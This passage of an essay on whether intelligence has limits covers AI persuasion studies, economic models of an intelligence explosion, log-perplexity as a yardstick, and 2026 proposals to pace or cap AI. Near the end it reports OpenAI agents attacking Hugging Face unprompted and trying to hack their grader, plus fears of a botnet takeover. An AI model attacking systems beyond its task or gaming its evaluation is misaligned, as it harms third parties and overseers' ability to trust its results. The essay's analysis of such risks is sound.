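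The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the view, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the AI's advantage. They gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their old conversations. After eight hours with it, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The AI normally answered almost at once, with nearly 300 words. In another condition, the researchers restricted it to the debaters' pace and length, about 92 seconds and 51 words per message, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

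An AI that types like a person is therefore about as persuasive as a very good debater. The AI's advantage in this experiment came entirely from speed and length, which is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind that does what people do but faster. The result also counts against the view that speed is irrelevant outside a few special areas, because conversation does not look like a task that needs superhuman speed.

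Strictly, the experiments don't refute the prediction, because it was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted such tests because people often give to charity voluntarily. Their objection is reasonable if the worry is that an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. But their more general claim, that human persuaders are close to the irreducible error, looks wrong for text conversations.

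They also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI. The evidence from mathematics in 2026 is mixed. According to *Quanta*, the Riemann proof took months of repeated work in which an expert guided the model. But most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt, with hardly any human involvement.

### Mistakes on easy questions

The same generation of models still gets some very easy questions wrong. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find simple. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

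The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved vision, and more time to reason helped far less with vision than with text. To find weak spots, the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores do not describe everyday use.

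An earlier test of vision found a much larger gap between people and models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) asked models to count things such as tangled loops and separate regions in a picture, which requires looking back and forth. People got 96.1% right, and the best model got 10.6%. That was in July, and developers have since released newer models.

Similarly, in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program well above the level of any professional. Another program had searched for KataGo's weaknesses and found that it could fail to notice when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, and Pelrine exploited this. A program can thus have a very high rating and still make a mistake that a club player would see, because the rating comes from ordinary games in which nobody tries to provoke that mistake.

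These failures count against the claim that superintelligence has arrived, because a model that proves new theorems and miscounts coffee mugs is not yet better than people at nearly all intellectual work. But they are not evidence that intelligence has a limit. People can count the mugs, so the task is possible, and the same is true of any task that people do better than machines. Only tasks on which the best people and the best machines are both stuck could point to a limit.

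### What a finite record can support

The weak form of the hypothesis has good support in Go and mathematics, where machines have gone well beyond anything people had achieved. Chess supports it too, if a 700-point lead counts as going far beyond people, although the ceiling there may now be close. Everyday weather forecasts can probably reach at most a few days further ahead, and nobody knows how much forecasts of world events can improve. These results don't measure intelligence as a whole, because researchers can compare machines with experts mostly in fields with clear right answers, where machines are also easiest to train.

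The strong form is harder to support, because it is a claim about every level of intelligence. Any record, even one with another thousand theorems in it, covers a finite number of machines. It can show that the level reached by the best of them is possible, but not that a higher level is possible, let alone that every later record-holder can be surpassed.

A plateau in performance cannot refute the strong form of the hypothesis either. Someone who tested Stockfish in early 2020 could have concluded from its slowing improvement that it was near the limit of chess ability, but it passed that supposed limit by about 100 points before the end of the year.

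## How fast the returns to research fall, 2017 to 2026

Machines have passed people in Go and mathematics, but that does not show when they will do so at everything else, which depends largely on research. If each advance in AI takes more work than the last, progress slows unless the amount of research keeps growing. AI systems that do research could provide that growth, and economists have calculated how fast research would have to grow to keep progress from slowing.

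### Ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured how much growth a given amount of research produces, and found it falling almost everywhere they looked. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took 18 times as much research as in 1971. Thorstad adds that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

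Good left out this effect, but it does not by itself rule out an explosion. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistors. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, r. It was about 5 for chips but, on Bloom's figures, only about a third for the US economy as a whole. Research became less productive in both cases, so the question for AI is how quickly that happens.

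### When progress speeds up

The usual model of research is

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·S^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed stock of computers, and S is the research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get as software improves. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

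If people do all the research, the percentage growth rate of A is c·S^λ·A^(−β), so growth is steady only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of S then allows λ/β doublings of A, so r is λ/β.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same computers, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation gives

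dA/dt = c′·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation with k = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if k is above 1, which means that λ is larger than β and r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer.

Solomonoff's model is the special case where β is 0 and λ is 1, so k is 2. Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Bostrom's recalcitrance also concern how these exponents compare. The advantage of r is that researchers can estimate it from past research, before any machine has improved itself.

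As long as r stayed above 1, progress would accelerate even if AI researchers never became more intelligent and better software only let a company run more of them.

### An estimate built in six steps

The most detailed attempt to quantify this is Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine an AI company that has replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no more computers after that, so only its software can improve.

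Research also needs computers for experiments, which reduces the benefit of extra thinking. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying λ by another exponent, α, so their r is αλ/β. They started from a measurement of how quickly researchers had reduced the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems, and then adjusted it.

| Step | r |
| --- | --- |
| Measured for image recognition | 1.4 |
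| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| The supply of computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines for which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Only the first number is a direct measurement of r. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between an estimate of 1.7 from toy experiments and one of 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the same steps would give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Davidson and Houlden therefore used a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. Under their distribution, r has about a 58% chance of starting above 1.

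They also had to guess how far software can improve. A person uses roughly 10^24 calculations to learn over a lifetime, and they assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient.

Human learning probably isn't the limit either. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of experience in 30 years, if it gets one a second. Developers of language models generally use about 20 pieces of text per adjustable number in the network, so by their standards a person has far too little data for such a large brain. People also spend much of their time learning things unrelated to their jobs. Davidson and Houlden add up guesses of this kind and put the ceiling 6 to 16 powers of ten above the first automated researcher.

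This is the closest anyone has come to estimating how much further AI software can improve, but it is very uncertain. Replying to a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson accepted that the range should be much wider, with more weight on dramatic outcomes. But Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

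### How much the ceiling matters

In Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, the automated researchers make software progress eight times as fast on their first day. Software recently doubled about every three months, so a doubling would then take about 11 days. The next table follows their equations from that point, with αλ set to 0.3.

| r at the start | Distance to the ceiling | Doublings in the first year |
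| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 10^10 | about 7 |
| 1.2 | 10^6 | about 17 |
| 1.2 | 10^10 | about 22 |
| 1.2 | 10^16 | about 28 |
| 1.2 | No ceiling | infinitely many, within 11 months |
| 3.6 | 10^10 | all 33, in just over 3 months |

The no-limits hypothesis seems to make an enormous difference here because of how Davidson and Houlden assume the ceiling works. They subtract a fixed amount from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Even a very distant ceiling therefore slows progress from the start. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after about six doublings, when software has improved only about 50-fold.

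On the logistic curve in the first section, a distant ceiling had almost no effect until growth came near it. Davidson and Houlden say their version of how returns fall is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative. If r stayed at 1.2 until just before the ceiling, all 33 doublings would take about seven and a half months. So how returns fall on the way to a limit can matter more than where the limit is, and nobody has measured how they fall for AI.

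Taking all uncertainties together, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works. These rates are much slower than the intelligence explosions of days or weeks that Bostrom thought plausible, but many people would still loosely call them a singularity. The probabilities are for what happens after full automation, so they don't predict when the acceleration will start.

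### Whether scarce computing blocks the loop

A company with a million AI researchers and the same number of computers would have very little computing power for each researcher's experiments. Whether this stops the acceleration depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily thinking can replace computing. Suppose the two are equally important at the start, and a company gets 100 times as much thinking but no more computing. If σ is 0.5, its effective research effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra thinking could more than double it. If σ is 1, the effort rises tenfold, and if σ is 2, it rises about thirtyfold.

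In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if the two can replace each other, companies should shift towards computing as it gets cheaper relative to wages. The companies did so, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

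But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the newest models, which have grown much faster than computing has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would be worthless without more large experiments. In that case, software progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as AI advanced, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

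So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions. The data are also so poor that Whitfill and Wu had to assume every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of the computing in OpenAI's 2024 research budget went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If the real ratio changed over the years, the second estimate of σ could be badly wrong.

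AI researchers whom Davidson and Houlden cite were more optimistic than that estimate. They thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by only 40%. This suggests that many experiments are optional, though it is only their opinion, and none of them had to work under such a cut.

A shortage of computing power also matters less over several years, because companies can buy more. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill compare the software loop with slower loops in which AI helps design better chips and then build more of them. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more computers. These slower loops all involve factories and power stations, so they are likely to take years rather than months.

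### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Two of Thorstad's five reasons to doubt that AI will improve explosively are the falling productivity of research and the risk of bottlenecks. He argues that AI researchers cannot escape falling productivity, because the ideas for solving a problem run out no matter who works on it. He is right, which is why β appears in the equation even when machines do all the research. But his argument leaves out S, the amount of research, which the machines would increase. Small declines in productivity add up over many steps, as he says, but so do small increases in the number of researchers.

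He also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Similar curves have produced wrong forecasts before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population growth, and it predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. On that day a little over 8 billion people were alive. Population growth had slowed long before it reached a physical limit, mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

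The example is a good warning against extending a curve for decades. It is weaker evidence against the claim that r is above 1. That claim is not extraordinary, since chips met the condition for more than 40 years. Thorstad could fairly reply that progress in chips did not require r to stay high while machines became thousands of times more intelligent than people. Davidson and Houlden partly agree with him, in that their r falls throughout.

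He also gives physical constraints as a reason. The smallest parts of a transistor are only about ten atoms wide, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply to hardware, but much less to software. The human brain shows that a very different design can learn from far less data than today's models need.

Thorstad's last reason is the most relevant to the no-limits hypothesis. He points out that the best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, yet hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only roughly linear gains in performance in each of five areas: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil.

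Part of the answer is that chess ratings, Go ratings and the range of weather forecasts understate progress, since the ratings are logarithmic and chaos makes each extra day of forecasting exponentially harder. Thorstad also asks for a plausible measure that rises exponentially. METR, which tests AI systems, has since provided one called the "time horizon". It is the time a person needs for software tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

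The better answer is that r already includes these weak returns. The estimate of r starts from how much research it took to make software more efficient, regardless of the effect on intelligence. But Thorstad's point still applies to anyone who infers intelligence directly from a graph of computing power, as Kurzweil came close to doing.

### A measure with a floor

Language models provide a much more precise record of diminishing returns. Developers train them to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Log-perplexity measures these predictions as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower number means better predictions.

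In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found that this error falls smoothly as developers use larger models, more text and more computing. Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the error, N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the number of tokens it learns from. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, but the 1.69 remains. It is called the irreducible term because text is partly unpredictable. If a text reports the tosses of a fair coin, for example, even a perfect predictor can only give each result a 50% chance, so its error is ln 2, about 0.69.

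DeepMind's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion adjustable values and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Its error, according to the formula, is about 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor of 1.69. Halving that 0.25 would take about 90 times as much computing. The exact floor is unknown, and other researchers who reanalysed the same data in 2024 estimated it at 1.82.

A small fall in average error can reflect a large gain in ability, so these results don't show that intelligence has a ceiling nearby, or that returns fall steeply on the way to it. Suppose one token in a thousand, such as the answer at the end of a calculation, can be predicted only by solving a hard problem. A model that goes from giving those tokens a 10% chance to giving them 90% has gained a valuable ability, but its average error falls by only 0.002.

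*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures showing that a small drop in log-perplexity can accompany a large gain in ability. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors. On OpenAI's internal test, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It was about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

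Those numbers can't be compared directly with Hoffmann's, because the text and the tokens differ. But they show that a measure with a floor can keep falling by small amounts while a system goes from writing passable essays to settling famous conjectures. The floor also isn't a maximum level of intelligence, because to predict human writing perfectly, a system would have to work out the results of experiments before reading them, which is more than the writers could do. The system can then improve further by practising on problems, as AlphaGo Zero did.

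Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know which ones. The drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would be about as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He proposed the measure partly as a basis for common limits on training. Several people quickly pointed out problems with it.

Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that companies split text into tokens differently. If a model has a log-perplexity of 0.76 on a passage of 1,000 tokens, its total error is 760. A company that splits the same passage into 1,200 tokens would report 0.63 for an equally good model. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to any fixed threshold. Dividing the total error by the number of letters instead of tokens would solve this if everyone used the same text.

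Log-perplexity also leaves out everything developers do after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had nearly three years earlier, yet was far more capable because OpenAI had taught its models to reason through problems step by step. Log-perplexity began to fall quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards, but until then, someone using it to predict superintelligence would have thought that progress had stopped in 2023.

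Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI admits it had little text that its models had not seen in training. GPT-4o also splits text differently from GPT-4, and the graph may not correct for that. So the figures are good evidence that small gains in prediction can come with large new abilities, but a poor basis for predicting when superintelligence will arrive. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody predicted which ability would appear at which point on the scale.

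### AI systems doing AI research

All the models assume that AI can take over the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company already delegates a growing share of AI development to its AI systems, but that no AI can yet design and develop its successor alone.

Whitfill and Wu report that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent built on a language model, found algorithms that cut the time needed to train such models by 1%. Developers were making training about three times as efficient every year, so this gain equaled about three days of ordinary progress.

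By 2026 models were doing much more of the daily work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Research may have sped up by less than that, because writing code is only part of it and much of the new code may add little.

Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models beat the researchers 50% of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time. This matters for the dispute about computing because a model that is better at choosing experiments needs fewer of them. Better thinking could therefore replace some computing, as Whitfill and Wu's first estimate suggests. But 64% is a modest lead, and the result does not show how much computing the better decisions would save.

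Tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their 2026 models show that the models' abilities are uneven. On optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable result, the models generally did better than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them. But they solved few of the complex debugging problems, so a company would probably still need people to find out why a training run had gone wrong.

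Studies of the research process also give mixed evidence. Chenglei Si and two colleagues found in 2025 that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated higher than people's ideas. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra then examined four attempts by AI to do research on its own, and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Research was clearly not yet fully automated when they published their results in January 2026.

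Gains that models make without help may also run out quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, autonomous work on algorithms has often reached diminishing returns, so a model that improves a program a lot in its first week may find little to improve in its second.

The results are consistent if models are now very good at well-defined parts of research but unreliable at completing whole projects. They make full automation of research within a few years plausible, but they do not show that progress will speed up after that. Whether it does still depends on r.

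### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it works today, with people still doing much of the research. In this loop, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research leads to better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if each improvement in algorithms leads to a larger one.

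They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past data, doubling the efficiency of training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They take r to be about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both roughly tripled each year. The extra 4.5 points must then double the research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

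The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them four times as productive. The best models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. On these figures, doubling efficiency increases research effort by just under 50%, about half the increase the loop needs.

The answer depends heavily on both inputs. In the table, a value above 1 means that progress would accelerate by itself.

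| Productivity gain from AI | If algorithms improve 3-fold a year | If they improve 10-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues cite sources for all of these inputs. The gains of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, and the tenfold figure is an estimate published in February 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The bottom right corner is therefore optimistic, but nobody can rule it out with public data. The tenfold figure may also reflect faster growth in research effort. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, r could still be 1 or less.

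The best-known sceptical case comes from Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam argues that on current evidence even fully automated research would not cause an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, that shortfall corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times since early 2025. This is near the bottom of the range in METR's survey, so Naam's figure is pessimistic but possible.

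His other arguments are that progress has needed exponentially growing resources and shows no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, and he says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. His case is strongest as a description of the present, because the loop's strength isn't constant. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. So a loop that is five times too weak today could still cross the threshold later.

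In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of its authors call their calibration very loose. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Forecasts of the timing vary accordingly. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, defends his prediction of superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He had spent much of the previous 18 months arguing that an inability to learn on the job held models back.

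Even an accelerating loop might not lead to superintelligence at once. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may speed up only some of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, training costs half as much but gets no cheaper until someone improves the other process. Some processes also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

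They also think that acceleration is more likely at first in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the rest of the economy. An explosion confined to those fields could produce thousands of new theorems and much cheaper software while new treatments still had to go through clinical trials. Ordinary progress could also change the world without any explosion. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, wrote in his introduction that the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way. He has since come to doubt that the explosion is the right thing to argue about (Smith 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

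## Proposals to set a ceiling by agreement, 2023 to 2026

Nobody knows whether AI research will start to accelerate on its own, but companies and governments have to make decisions before they find out. Their beliefs about the limits of intelligence affect those decisions. If there were a natural ceiling just above the human level, nobody would have to decide how intelligent machines should become. Without one, machines could keep improving until a practical obstacle or people stopped them.

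Being first is also more valuable when the ceiling is distant. Suppose two companies each double their systems' capability every six months, and one is six months ahead. Without a ceiling, the leader's system stays twice as capable as its rival's. With a ceiling at eight times the rival's present level, the leader reaches it in a year and the rival catches up six months later.

People who accept the hypothesis therefore have a stronger reason to race. They also have a stronger reason to stop, because a system that could become far more intelligent than people is more dangerous than one that could not.

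### The accelerationist case

The best-known argument for racing is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He wanted to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He also argued that people would die as a result of any slowdown in AI, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

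Andreessen described accelerationism as a deliberate effort to make sure that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true, though a real law would hold without such an effort. He treated endless growth as something people could fail to achieve if they lost confidence in it, and he listed "existential risk" and "the limits of growth" among the slogans of a long campaign to demoralise society.

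Andreessen's argument about lives can be checked with a rough calculation. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million deaths that it could have prevented. But if AI might also kill all eight billion people, that delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as it cut the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. His conclusion therefore holds only if the risk is tiny or delay would barely reduce it. In an essay that June, he had argued that the risk was tiny, writing that AI is not alive and does not want anything.

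Some accelerationists accept a slower pace because they think it will prevent longer delays later. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". For example, an accident that led governments to ban large models would delay AI development far more than a few months of extra testing would.

### Closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre, like Andreessen, believes that machines can far surpass people. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that human intelligence is "by no means a limit". He expects that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, keep track of far more at once, and form groups larger and more effective than any human organisation.

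Aguirre concludes that people should not build such systems. He argues that nobody could control a system they can neither understand nor predict, and that competition would make this worse. Companies and countries race because each thinks that intelligence will give it power, but he expects the AI to end up with it instead. He thinks many of the dangers would remain even if researchers learned to make AI reliably do what people want.

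Aguirre wants to close the "gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the best people. He would still allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties, such as a superhuman program for a single task or a general assistant under close supervision. This partly avoids Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity, because Aguirre only needs to recognise the dangerous combination, not rank every system on one scale.

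Aguirre proposes keeping the gates closed with hard caps on the computing used to train and run AI. Governments would write the caps into law, and chipmakers would build them into the chips. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. He leaves open the possibility of more powerful systems later, once people understand how to build and govern them safely and humanity as a whole has decided to go ahead.

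In October 2025 his institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. This range suggests that the worry extends beyond one political camp. The signatories did not say who would enforce the ban or who would judge whether scientists agreed.

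### A speed limit on self-improvement

By 2026, some AI companies were themselves asking for restraint. In June, Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet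 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The incident also weakens Andreessen's claim that AI does not want anything, because the agents pursued aims that nobody had given them, whether or not they wanted anything in the human sense.

Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when some researchers called for a pause. He thought the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are informative enough that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

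Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He also called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, but did not specify the limit until 30 November.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would stop a company from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants a rule that would distinguish ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from a chain of models that build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

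The next table shows the most that self-improvement could achieve in a year under each wait, assuming the newest model could build its successor instantly once the wait ended.

| Wait after each new model | Generations in a year | Total gain if each is 10% better | Total gain if each is twice as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 26 | about 12-fold | about 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | about 1.8-fold | 64-fold |
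| 90 days | 4 | about 1.5-fold | 16-fold |

Any fixed wait, even a single day, would prevent a strict singularity if every company observed it, because the time between rounds of improvement could not shrink towards zero. But a loose singularity could easily happen even if every company followed the 14-day rule.

Models take months to build, so a two-week wait makes little difference. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If this help cut the time for each generation from six months to three, a 14-day wait would add back less than a sixth of the time saved, and a 90-day wait would add back nearly all of it. These figures overstate the effect, because older models could keep doing research during the wait.

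Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay let the company move people to security work and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is some evidence that a short delay can be useful, though it does not show how much safer the next model will be.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that slowing down is not enough. He supposes that six generations of self-improving models separate us from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that model by 84 days. He compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is nearby but not where the edge is, and says the driver should stop the car.

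At 90 days each, six waits would delay development by about a year and a half, which is within the range Amodei considers valuable. Häggström complains that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. Amodei responds to calls for a full stop by arguing that it is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely.

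Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will push its rivals to match them, which works best if Anthropic is in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this also pushes the rivals to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate.

### The Curve and OpenAI's evolving limits

A limit on speed does not restrict how capable machines may eventually become. In early October, several speakers at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, proposed limiting intelligence itself. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) calls this the most striking idea he heard there. The conference's rules prevented him from naming the speakers, and they gave few details. He writes that the limit could amount to a ban on superhuman systems, depending on where AI companies set it.

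OpenAI made a public proposal of this kind on 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay came out. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose two principles: that there should be "evolving limits" on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to show their safeguards are good enough before they pass each new threshold.

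They do not think making AI safe in the usual sense would be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved.

Altman and Brockman suggest log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also tie the limits to conditions, so there is no timetable.

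They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI took a similar position in *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023. The company wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a way to do this. More than three years later, it still has not said how they would decide.

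### Finding something to cap

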